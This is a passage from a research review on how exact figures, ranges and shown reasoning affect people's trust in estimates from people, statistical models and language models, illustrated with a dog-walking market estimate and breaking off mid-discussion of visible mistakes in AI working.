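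A later study, Schultze and Loschelder's *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking* (2020), supports the finding about advice. Their preregistered experiment with 195 people tested whether people follow advice more as it becomes more exact, or start to discount it once it becomes too exact. People followed more exact advice more, though not at every step, and they did not start to discount the most exact advice. Those who followed the advice more also thought it was better, which suggests that they took exactness as a sign of quality. But the experiment did not manipulate how good the advice seemed, so it could not show that this impression caused people to follow the advice more.

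People may prefer a precise estimate even when they know it is wrong. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster had people rank estimates by preference. In one example, which they repeated in their 1997 paper, people saw two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, 140 to 150 and 50 to 300. The researchers told them the true number was 159, which only the wide range contained, but 90% still said the narrow range was better.

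This is less odd than it looks, because someone who needed a single figure would have done slightly better with the narrow range, even though it was wrong. Its midpoint, 145, is 14 away from the truth, while the midpoint of the wide range, 175, is 16 away.

Yaniv and Foster explain the preference as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They measure the error of a range relative to the precision it claims:

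normalised error = (t − m) / g

where t is the true value, m is the middle of the range and g is its width. For the UN question, the ranges 120 to 140 and 130 to 132 miss by similar distances, but their normalised errors are about 1.5 and 14, because the second claims far more precision. Widening a range reduces this error but also makes the range less useful, and people accept some error in return for a more useful answer.

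Speakers have another reason to be too exact, because listeners can tell immediately how informative an estimate is but learn how accurate it was only later, if at all. The owner of the dog-walking business would probably find $592,207 more satisfying than "$148,000 to $2.4 million", and may never learn the true figure.

### When too much precision backfires

Extra digits don't impress everyone. Loschelder, Friese and colleagues (2016) noted in *The too-much precision effect* that more exact opening prices had been stronger anchors in all 49 earlier studies. This consistency may be partly because researchers did not publish their failures. Almost all the participants had also been amateurs.

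Loschelder and colleagues ran five experiments with 1,320 people, many of them professionals. In the first, 223 estate agents and 230 people from other occupations read a listing for a house. The listed price ranged from a round €980,000 to figures such as €978,781.63. For each extra digit, the amateurs were willing to pay about €30,000 more on average. The most the agents would pay also rose up to about five digits, then fell.

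Very exact prices can lose some of their influence even when they don't include cents. In another experiment, estate agents imagined buying a chemical plant. Their average counteroffer was €16.9 million when the seller asked for €26,000,000, and €19.1 million when the seller asked for €25,750,000. When the seller asked for €25,748,637, the average counteroffer was only €17.4 million.

The researchers also compared car mechanics with car salespeople to separate negotiating experience from product knowledge. The table shows the average maximum price each group would pay for a year-old Peugeot.

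| Seller's opening price | Mechanics | Salespeople |
|---|---|---|
| €28,000 | €21,875 | €22,447 |
| €27,830 or €28,170 | €23,285 | €23,931 |
| €27,837.63 or €28,162.37 | €23,586 | €20,929 |
| The same exact price with a reason | €24,222 | €23,350 |

The seller's reason was that they had corrected an expert's appraisal to allow for inspections by licensed dealers, a small scratch and long-distance use. The seller did not say how much any of these changed the price, but the explanation raised the salespeople's limit by about €2,400. A model's list of inputs might reassure sceptical readers in a similar way, though the experiment did not involve AI.

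Professionals rated sellers with very exact prices as less competent, and these ratings statistically accounted for the drop in what they would pay. The exactness of people's own counteroffers did not account for the drop, which is evidence against the idea that precise prices work by making people think on a finer scale.

These results have some weaknesses. In the first two experiments, the difference in shape between the experts' and amateurs' curves fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Asking prices also differ from estimates, because an asking price is a move in a negotiation and an estimate is supposed to be true. The later study of advice did not find that precision backfired, but this is compatible with the earlier results if its participants were amateurs at the task.

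The review *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes a "congruence principle", proposed by the psychologists Budescu and Wallsten, that an estimate should be only as exact as the uncertainty allows. Speakers seem less credible if they give a single figure for something that nobody can calculate. But readers can notice the mismatch only if they know what can be calculated. An estate agent knows that nobody can value a house to the cent, but someone asking about dog walking may not know whether figures for the city exist. The review also notes that sounding confident backfires once people learn how accurate the speaker was.

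Ordinary readers sometimes find decimals slightly less believable. Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, had 3,422 US adults use a mock website that appeared to calculate their lifetime risk of kidney cancer. It showed each person a risk of 2% or a nearby figure with up to three decimal places, such as 1.867%. The whole number was rated most believable on average, and 7% to 10% more people found it highly believable. The difference in average ratings was tiny, though, and when people compared two of the figures directly, large majorities thought they were equally believable.

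This fits the DVD experiment, in which a computer's price had no more influence when it was exact. People may also have doubted that a short questionnaire could measure anyone's cancer risk to a thousandth of a percentage point.

### Irrelevant equations and the pull of numbers

Mathematics can make a text more impressive even when it has nothing to do with the subject. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two research abstracts from 0 to 100. One was about how a group of foragers shared food, and the other about how a criminal record affected job applications. Eriksson added a sentence to one of them, chosen at random, containing an equation that came from an unrelated paper on reaction times and made no sense in either abstract.

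| Field of degree | People | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 points |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 points |
| Everyone | 200 | 4.7 points |

Only the last three results were statistically significant. The average gain was small, less than a quarter of a standard deviation, but if the equation had any effect, it should have lowered the ratings. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

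Eriksson suspects that people without mathematical training could not evaluate the equation and were in awe of it, but did not test this. There seems to be no direct replication. The nearest support is a 2008 experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological findings more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists. The arithmetic in the dog-walking table is relevant and easy to follow, so if it impresses readers, it may do so for a different reason.

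Numbers can also draw attention away from information presented in other ways. Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts*, call this "quantification fixation". In one of their experiments, 1,000 people chose between a cheaper hotel and a more expensive one with a better rating. Half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols, and 51.6% of them chose the expensive hotel. The other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars, and 33.0% of them chose it. Everyone knew the possible range of prices and ratings, so the symbols conveyed roughly the same information as the numbers.

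Chang and colleagues used a choice between restaurants to test whether readers took a number as a hint about what mattered most, which would be another case of Grice's reasoning. The share of people who thought cost was more important than travel time was similar whether the cost (72.4%) or the travel time (76.4%) was shown as a number. The researchers conclude that numbers have more influence because they are easier to compare. The effect was weaker when the numbers were harder to process and stronger among people who felt comfortable with numbers, but actual numerical skill made no difference.

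They preregistered 21 experiments with more than 23,000 people, and some of the experiments involved real hiring tasks and donations. The effect appeared in 20 of them, and the other tested a possible explanation. This is much stronger evidence than a single experiment, though it all comes from one team. The experiments tested whether seeing a number at all matters, rather than how exact the number is, and they did not use guessed figures. If the effect extends to guesses, someone who has a figure for the dog-walking market but only a description of the local competition may give the figure too much weight.

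### Remembering and using exact figures

People find exact figures harder to work with than round ones. Nguyen and colleagues showed 1,047 people three short news articles containing six numbers of interest. One group read, for example, that a university system had offered places to 28,752 transfer students out of 41,282 applicants, while the other group saw these figures rounded to 30,000 and 40,000. Everyone then tried to recall the numbers and use them to estimate new quantities, such as the share of applicants who received an offer.

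The researchers counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the exact value. People who had read round numbers never saw the exact values but still did better, recalling 68% of the numbers correctly compared with 49% for the other group. The gap was wider for the estimates, at 60% compared with 27%. People who had seen exact numbers also made more mistakes when calculating with the figures they remembered. Some remembered the first digit but not the number of digits, recalling 40,108 as 4,000.

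The researchers had adjusted the figures so that rounding never changed them by more than 10%. Rounding 1,450 to 1,000 would change it by much more, and might not help. However, other evidence also suggests that round numbers are easier to remember. In an earlier experiment that Nguyen and colleagues cite, people remembered round totals from addition problems better than exact ones. Witteman and colleagues also found that people were more likely to recall a risk approximately when it was given as 2% than when it had decimals.

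Readers may want fewer digits than writers give them. In a survey of 72 people by Nguyen and colleagues, about 80% thought two or three leading digits were suitable for a news story, as in "about 5.3 million". When the researchers wrote the numbers out in full, without words such as "million", people preferred more digits for larger numbers. A figure such as $592,207 may therefore look normal to many readers even though it is hard to remember and use. Readers can easily divide 32,000 walks a week by 40 per walker in their heads, but they may be more inclined to leave the arithmetic to the model if the figure is 32,011.

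## Do exact numbers raise trust in AI and statistical advice?

Exact figures usually make a person seem better informed, but the evidence on figures from a computer is less consistent. In Zhang and Schwarz's DVD experiment, odd cents made no reliable difference when a program seemed to have calculated the price. Visitors to the mock cancer website found decimals slightly less believable than whole numbers. Neither experiment presented the computer as AI, and people may expect more from a system called AI.

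### Recommendations from AI

*When do you trust AI?* (Kim, Giroux and Lee, 2021) reports five studies of how consumers respond to precise or imprecise information from AI. People rated the precise information more highly and said they were more likely to act on it. In three of the studies, trust statistically accounted for the effect, which fits the idea that people take exactness as a sign of competence. This can't prove that trust was the cause, because the researchers varied how exact the numbers were but only measured trust.

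The effect also depended on what else people knew. It changed with the accuracy of the AI's information in the third study and with the objective quality of the recommended products in the fourth. Someone given an estimate of $592,207 for a city's dog walking usually has no comparable information, because nobody has tested the model on that question and there is no product to inspect.

Kim and colleagues published their work in May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT's release. Consumers then mostly met AI as software that recommended products, often using sales and customer data, so they had some reason to assume that an exact figure was calculated from real inputs. People may or may not make the same assumption about a chatbot, which can also converse and write poems. The studies measured evaluations and intentions, so they are evidence about trust more than reliance, and they can't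 show whether the extra trust led to worse decisions.

Exactness can also make people suspicious of AI. *When Precision Backfires* (2026) examines whether an exact price from an AI recommendation agent makes tourists suspect price discrimination, the practice of charging customers different amounts for the same thing. The effect depends on how much a person generally trusts AI to be competent. One plausible reason is that an exact price looks calculated for a particular customer. Readers have less reason to worry about this with an estimate of a city's spending, since the model isn't selling them anything.

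### Adding statistics to a chatbot's answer

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 US adults to judge 24 statements, half factual claims and half opinions. Participants rated each statement on a slider from 0% (certainly false, or complete disagreement) to 100% (certainly true, or complete agreement). They couldn't choose 50%, so they had to take a side. They then read a response written by a language model and rated the statement again.

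The researchers varied the detail and tone of the responses. A response with little detail had one citation, one key fact and at most one statistic, while a detailed response had at least two of each. The tone was hesitant (with words such as "might"), plain, or assertive (with words such as "undoubtedly"). The table shows how much each change added, after allowing for differences such as how strongly people held their first opinion.

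| Outcome | More detail | Plain instead of hesitant tone | Assertive instead of hesitant tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of switching sides | 2.4 times higher | 2.1 times higher | No reliable change |
| Movement towards the AI's position, in points on the slider | 3.7 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| Influence that people reported, out of 100 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 6.0 |

Because of how the researchers set up their statistical model, the figures for detail describe hesitant responses, and the figures for tone describe responses with little detail. The researchers found no reliable sign that the effect of detail on people's beliefs depended on tone. The effect on reported influence had only borderline statistical significance.

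Detail therefore had a modest effect on how far people's opinions moved and a larger one on whether they changed sides. People whose first opinion was weak moved much further, and the level of detail made more difference to them. This is relevant to people who ask a model for an estimate because they have no figure of their own. Like the responses that changed people's minds most, the dog-walking table has several numbers and doesn't hedge.

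But this experiment can't show that the numbers were responsible. Statistics always increased together with citations and facts, and any of the three could have produced the whole effect. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people question chatbots' answers, cites earlier work in which citations raised trust even when they supported the answer only weakly. The experiment also compared more statistics with fewer, rather than some with none, because some responses with little detail already contained one. Whether the statistics were round or exact didn't affect which group a response belonged to.

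The experiment also can't show whether people rely too much on AI for facts, because the AI was always right in the fact-checking task. Wu and colleagues chose this design so that differences in accuracy would not interfere with the effects of detail and tone. People's judgements were correct 63.3% of the time before they read the response and 80.0% afterwards, so they would have done better to follow the AI more. In signal detection terms, the experiment measured how often people accept right answers but not how often they accept wrong ones. The opinion task couldn't measure this either, because it had no right answers.

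The researchers also excluded ten people who got less than half of the factual claims right. Since the AI was always right, this probably removed some of the people who paid the least attention to its answers, though ten are too few to change the results much. Misreading was more common. People misidentified which side the AI had taken in 9.8% of cases, so some of the resistance to its answers was probably confusion.

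### Adding a range to a best guess

If exact numbers persuade people because they sound certain, admitting uncertainty should make advice less persuasive. Gaertig and Simmons tested this with numerical ranges in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, which reports 12 preregistered studies with 17,615 people. The advice came from a statistical model in ten of the studies and from a human adviser in the other two.

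In a typical study, people predicted the total points in an American football game. They then saw a statistical model's prediction and chose whether to submit their own or the model's, with a small bonus for accuracy. One group read only that the model's best prediction was 45 points. The other group also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60.

In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with a range, and in seven of them the difference was statistically significant. The table gives results from six of the studies, including the only one in which people followed the advice less when it came with a range.

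| Prediction | People | Chose the advice without a range | Chose the advice with a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a basketball game | 377 | 18.7% | 25.0% |
| Points in basketball games, with one choice for all games | 376 | 10.4% | 17.5% |
| Hits in a baseball game | 1,076 | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| Hits in a baseball game, with random advice | 1,233 | 31.1% | 35.4% |
| Points in an American football game | 3,842 | 30.4% | 33.1% |
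| Other people's answers to a survey | 1,959 | 34.8% | 40.6% or 40.8% |

The last row has two figures because Gaertig and Simmons tested two ranges. When the adviser's best guess was that 56 out of 100 people preferred politics to sport, the adviser gave either a 75% chance that the number was between 50 and 62 or a 95% chance that it was between 46 and 66. The two ranges had almost the same effect. People rated the adviser's guesses as slightly more accurate when they saw a range (5.7 or 5.8 out of 9, compared with 5.4 without one), even though the guesses were the same. Seeing a range didn't change how they rated their own guesses.

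Across the ten sports studies, a range typically increased the use of advice by about three percentage points. An effect this small would be easy to miss in a single experiment, but its direction was consistent across several kinds of question and ways of measuring it.

Two of the studies used a finer measure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

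The weight of advice is 0 if people ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. Suppose the owner of the dog-walking business first guesses $200,000, reads the model's estimate of $592,207 and settles on $396,000. The owner has moved about halfway, so the weight of advice is about 0.5. In July 2020, 3,622 people predicted how many confirmed COVID-19 deaths the US would have by 1 August. The average weight of advice was 0.48 when they saw only a model's best prediction, and 0.52 when they also saw its range.

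### Why people might like a range

Earlier research seems to conflict with these results, but it tested a different choice. In Yaniv and Foster's example, people had to choose between two ranges, and 90% preferred a narrow one that missed the truth to a wide, less informative one that contained it. Gaertig and Simmons gave everyone a best guess and added the range to it, so people lost no information. Gaertig and Simmons didn't test whether "45 points" is more persuasive than "about 50". An exact figure and a range could each make advice more convincing, because both suggest that somebody did a proper calculation.

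The researchers suggest that people know they can't predict a football score exactly, and find an adviser who admits this more credible. The presence of a range mattered more than its width, which fits this explanation.

A range also lets people check their own guesses. Most of the effect was among people whose first guess was outside the range. In the COVID-19 study, the range raised the weight of advice from 0.49 to 0.56 in this group. Among people whose guess was inside the range, it lowered the weight from 0.43 to 0.37, perhaps because they took the range as confirmation that their own figure was reasonable. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the pattern varied between studies. We also can't infer much from it about people who have no first guess to compare with the range.

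### A range may not reduce reliance

These studies suggest that adding "probably between $148,000 and $2.4 million" to a model's estimate of $592,207 could make some readers more likely to use the estimate, even if the range is meant to prevent misplaced trust. Whether that is harmful depends on how good the estimate is.

In most of the studies, the extra reliance was useful. The predictions were more accurate than people's own, except where the researchers had deliberately made the advice random. But people chose the predictions less than half the time in nearly every study. Giving a range moved people a little closer to the best strategy.

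The study with random advice is more worrying because a range raised the share of choices that went to the adviser by about four percentage points, even though the adviser's baseball predictions were worse on average than people's own. Among people whose own guess was outside the range, the share rose from 45.8% to 58.8%. Some of their guesses may have been so extreme that even random advice was better, so the increase may not all be overreliance. In another baseball study, people chose good advice about eight percentage points more often than random advice, so they could partly tell the two apart, but there was no sign that a range helped them do so.

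Seeing the adviser's record didn't reliably change the effect of a range either. In three of the studies, Gaertig and Simmons showed some people a list of the adviser's earlier predictions next to the actual results. In two, people who saw the list followed the advice four or five points less often, and in the third they followed it nine points more often. The researchers think the list in the third study may have helped because people could also learn from it how many hits are normal in a baseball game.

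A language model's ranges are often worse than the ones in these studies, which came mostly from past results, betting odds or published forecasts. When Hobor and colleagues tested language models, the models' 95% ranges contained the true value less than half the time. If readers respond mainly to the presence of a range, as the survey study suggests, they may trust a range that is too narrow as much as a good one, and it could then add to the estimate's false precision.

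The dog-walking range, $148,000 to $2.4 million, is also much wider than the football range of 30 to 60 points. Its upper limit is 16 times its lower limit, compared with only twice for football. Gaertig and Simmons limit their conclusion to ranges of a reasonable size, and a reader might well decide that the dog-walking range is useless and ignore the whole answer. All their participants were also Americans recruited online, and none learned how their predictions turned out. The researchers think people may be less tolerant of uncertainty about medical decisions.

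Even a range that increases acceptance of the best guess can be worth giving. The studies measured whether people used the best guess, not how they would use the rest of the information. Given a range, the owner of the dog-walking business could put $592,207 in the plan but hire only as many walkers as a market of $148,000 would support. Hedging in words, such as "I'm not sure, but", may affect people differently from a numerical range.

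### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied only the exactness of the guessed numbers in a language model's working, or only their presence.

The closest study, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), tested how people use an AI's numerical estimates. It showed 400 people photographs of two glass jars, one holding 403 chickpeas and the other 856 jellybeans. Each person estimated the number in a jar, read advice from GPT-4o (OpenAI's leading model at the time), and estimated again. Participants earned a bonus for being within 10% of the true number. They also answered logic questions from a law school entrance test.

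GPT-4o's advice was a Fermi estimate with all its working. For the chickpeas, one version went as follows:

1. Assume that the jar is 10 cm high and 6 cm across, which gives a volume of 282.6 cm³.
2. Assume that a chickpea is a sphere 1 cm across, which gives a volume of 0.52 cm³.
3. Divide the first volume by the second to get approximately 544 chickpeas.

This is 35% too high. Another version used the same method but with an assumed jar height of 12 cm and width of 7 cm. Its estimate was 887, more than twice the true number, although each measurement had changed by only a centimetre or two. Neither version allowed for the air between the chickpeas. GPT-4o's advice about jellybeans included a 35% allowance for air, and its answer of 872 was within 2% of the truth. The same allowance would have reduced the first chickpea estimate to about 354, which is 12% too low.

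The researchers selected advice at five levels, from far too low to far too high, and gave each person one of them at random. They left out cases where the advice was close to a person's first guess. In 80% of the remaining cases people moved at least slightly towards the advice, and in 61% they moved more than halfway. In 33% they adopted it almost exactly, even though the working described the measurements as assumptions.

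The advice did not make people more accurate overall. Their average error was 45.7% before they saw it and 47.0% afterwards. This is partly because bad advice was as common as good advice. But if people had always chosen whichever was closer to the truth, their own guess or GPT-4o's, their average error would have fallen to 29.0%, so they were failing to separate the good estimates from the bad ones.

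The experiment doesn't show whether the arithmetic led people to follow the advice, because no group saw "about 500 chickpeas" without any working, or the same working with rounder numbers. People might have followed a bare answer just as often. One group saw the working without its last step, so they had to divide the volume of the jar by the volume of a chickpea themselves. They gave the advice less weight and were better at rejecting bad advice. On the broadest measure, which counted any movement towards the advice as reliance, they also missed more good advice. Bo and colleagues think some people may not have considered the calculation worth the effort. The result shows that people rely less on an answer when they have to finish the calculation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of seeing numbers.

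*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) did vary the numbers, but its readers were language models. It tested how six models weigh sources that disagree. Adding a sound method and statistics to the least trusted source's claim made it the one the models favoured most, and adding impossible statistics had nearly the same effect. The models could object to a claim when they saw it alone and were told to review its statistics, but they didn't apply the same scrutiny when comparing sources. According to the paper, people stop being impressed by precise numbers once they recognise them as impossible. That wouldn't help in the dog-walking example, where 6% and 2.7 walks a week are both possible. The results also suggest that a second model, asked which of two estimates to believe, may simply favour the one with more statistics.

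The missing experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could collect a model's estimates for questions with known answers and show people each estimate in full or rounded, with or without the guessed arithmetic behind it. For the dog-walking question, the four versions would be $592,207 and "about $600,000", each with and without the table of inputs. The table shown with the rounded estimate would need rounded inputs too, because 2.7 walks a week looks like a measurement. With enough good and bad estimates in each group, the researchers could measure both how well people tell good estimates from bad ones and how willing they are to accept answers in general.

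Such an experiment would need roughly 3,900 people in each group if each person judged one estimate. That would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a change of three percentage points in acceptance due to exactness, which is about as much as a range changed acceptance in the sports studies. They would need considerably fewer people if each person judged a dozen or so estimates, as participants in most of the sports studies did with games.

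## Does showing the working lead people to accept wrong answers?

Many experiments have compared AI answers with and without supporting reasons. Participants see an answer, either alone or with steps that seem to justify it, and decide whether to accept it. Few of these experiments involve estimates made from guesses, but the participants are in much the same position as someone reading the dog-walking table. Because the researchers know which answers are right, they can see whether the steps help participants separate right answers from wrong ones or make every answer more persuasive.

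### Explanations before chatbots

Many researchers expected AI systems to be safer if they explained their recommendations, because people could then spot the bad ones. Early experiments seemed to confirm this, since people who saw explanations made more accurate decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out a weakness in that evidence. The AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the people, so anything that persuaded them to agree with it would make them more accurate too. In the task of spotting fake hotel reviews, for example, people with the AI's help were right 75% of the time, well below the AI alone.

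Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some people saw only its recommendation and confidence level. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

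Overall, the explanations made almost no difference to accuracy. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time without an explanation and 88% with one. But these averages combine two opposite effects. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and, on the beer reviews and the logic questions, less accurate when it was wrong.

The logic questions more closely resemble a chatbot showing its working. Software at the time could not write good enough arguments, so one of the researchers wrote them, including one for each wrong option. People did worse when they read a reasonable-sounding argument for a wrong answer than when they saw the wrong answer alone.

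The book reviews were an exception, because explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see where the AI had misread a review. People also found out after each review whether they had been right, so they may have learned to rely on the AI less. Someone who asks a chatbot about dog walking probably has neither advantage.

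### Answers with and without reasons

Kim and colleagues ran a similar test with text from a language model. They asked 308 people yes-or-no and either-or questions with surprising answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. In a pilot study, fewer than half of the people had answered each question correctly without help. Each participant answered eight questions, each after reading a response from a fictional AI system called "Theta". The researchers had prepared these responses with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity, and half of them were correct. Each response was either a one-sentence answer or an answer with a paragraph of explanation, and either kind could include links to three sources.

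| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

The surprising negative differences result from the choice of questions. Most people's first guess was wrong, so they often agreed with Theta's wrong answers because they already believed them. Agreement therefore partly reflects reliance on the AI and partly coincidence.

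Explanations raised agreement with wrong answers by 4.6 points and with right answers by 11.0 points, so they didn't make people worse at telling the two apart. Kim and colleagues reported no reliable difference between the two increases, and the most cautious interpretation is that explanations made people more willing to agree in general. The researchers produced the explanations for wrong answers simply by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct.

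Sources, by contrast, raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, a statistically reliable difference. The links were real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of links from chatbots. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong and had given sources, people who clicked on one reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, though those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. In the dog-walking table, a link to census data could support the 520,000 households, but there may be nothing to link to for the 6% of dog owners who use a paid walker.

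An explanation can add length as well as content to an answer, and readers may respond to the length alone. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this in experiments with 301 people for *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Each person read a model's answers to 40 exam or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old.

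In one experiment, researchers varied the length of the response. The shortest version, with a median of nine words, stated the answer and how sure the model was, for example "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." The others added a rationale, either short (a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model) or long (64 to 115). People were more confident in answers with a short rationale than in those with none, and more confident still when the rationale was long.

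Seeing a long rationale made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability with the AUC, the chance that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. People averaged 0.57 when they saw no rationale and 0.54 when they saw a long one, and the analysis found moderate evidence of no difference. Both scores are low partly because the researchers assigned the "sure" and "not sure" wording without regard to whether the answer was right, which made it misleading about half the time.

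In another experiment, people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities assigned to possible answers, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. This internal confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

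People also overestimated how often the models were right, but this may partly reflect the choice of questions. The researchers picked an unusually large share of questions the models were unsure about, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People who based their expectations on normal use would have been too optimistic. The choice of questions doesn't explain the low discrimination scores as easily.

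Steyvers and colleagues then simulated wording that matched the model's internal confidence by keeping only the cases in which it did. In those cases, people's estimates were more accurate and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the answers they chose on the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate than before, because they had learned that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to find a better one. The same would often happen to someone reading an estimate of the size of an unfamiliar market.

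### Reasoning traces on exam problems

The explanations in these experiments were mostly short paragraphs. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) also tested reasoning traces, which are much longer. The mathematics, physics and chemistry problems came from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants were high school graduates who could follow some of the reasoning but usually could not solve the problems themselves.

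The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. Everyone saw answers from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, but the groups saw different material with them:

- the answer only
- the full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace, written by a second model
- a one-sided explanation, in which a third model argued that the answer was right
- arguments for and against the answer, also from the third model.

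The last two are post-hoc explanations, which the model wrote to fit an existing answer. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Half of the problems were the same for everyone, and the rest were chosen at random from a larger set.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

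| Shown to the group | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

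The researchers conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only seeing arguments both for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They also report in their introduction that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone.

The researchers' own results don't support the claim that showing the working leads people to accept wrong answers. False trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer, as the researchers acknowledge in a footnote. Reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. If a trace made people accept answers whether or not they were right, both figures would have risen. The trace did as well as the arguments for and against on the difference between the two acceptance rates, which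 is the measure that matters most here.

One-sided explanations were the only kind whose readers accepted more wrong answers than people who saw no explanation. They accepted 58.0% of the wrong answers, about four points more, and about 14 points more of the right ones. Because the increase was larger for right answers, false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was lower in this group (43.9% compared with 47.3%). False trust is therefore a poor guide to overreliance on its own.

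False trust also depends on how often the model is right. The researchers kept the model's accuracy at 50% so that mistakes would be common enough to study. At that accuracy, someone who accepted every answer would have a false trust score of 50%. If the model were right 90% of the time, the same person would score 10%.

Showing people arguments for and against an answer lowered their acceptance of wrong answers by about seven points and raised their acceptance of right ones by about the same amount. Bansal and colleagues had earlier tried a similar approach, highlighting evidence for a second answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't reliably improve.

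An example from Palod and colleagues' study suggests why an argument against an answer may have limited value. DeepSeek R1 had correctly solved an integral. The argument for its answer went through the solution, while the argument against it listed mistakes somebody could make, such as forgetting to halve a result, without identifying any in the solution. A reader who can't do the integral has to guess whether such a warning applies. The argument against $592,207 could be more useful if it named the 6% as the weakest guess, but nobody appears to have tested whether models pick out the right input.

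### How strong is the evidence on traces?

Each group had 25 people, so every percentage in the table comes from about 100 judgements. Palod and colleagues tested for statistical significance only by comparing each group with the one that saw arguments for and against. They didn't test traces against the answer alone, so they had no basis for calling a trace's effect significant in either direction.

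Twelve of the paper's tests concern how well people judged the answers, and two gave significant results. People who saw only the answer made fewer correct judgements than people who saw both sides (p = 0.032), and people who saw a one-sided explanation accepted more wrong answers than people who saw both sides (p = 0.017). One or two results like these can occur by chance in 12 tests, and neither would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The paper also includes a simpler comparison of the percentages, in which the uncertainty ranges for both differences include zero.

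In the test closest to measuring overreliance, people who saw both sides accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the answer, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.156). To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 54.2% to 46.9%, a study would need about 730 judgements of wrong answers per group, or more than 180 people per group judging four each.

The favourable result for traces is uncertain for the same reason. The trace widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones by about 15 points. A rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent gives a 95% range from −4 to 34 points, and the range for showing arguments for and against is nearly identical. The data are compatible with either approach having a large benefit or none. They are not good evidence that traces cause people to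 accept more wrong answers.

Before seeing each answer, people said whether they could solve the problem. Those who said they couldn't are the most like a person with no idea how much a city spends on dog walking. They judged 46.7% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer, 51.2% with a one-sided explanation, 56.7% with arguments for and against, and 58.9% with a trace. These groups are even smaller, so the order could easily change in another experiment.

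People rated the one-sided explanations as helpful 83.0% of the time and the traces only 56.5% of the time, although a different model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards. They were much more likely to accept an answer when they found the trace helpful for understanding how the model had reached it, but the answers they accepted were not more reliable. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of answers, and 43.9% of those were wrong. When they did not, they accepted 35.6%, and 35.5% of those were wrong.

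### When the working contains a visible mistake

Showing the working might still protect readers if they reject an answer when they see a mistake in the working. Kim and colleagues could examine this because three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In the question about Brazil, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live there. It then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half.

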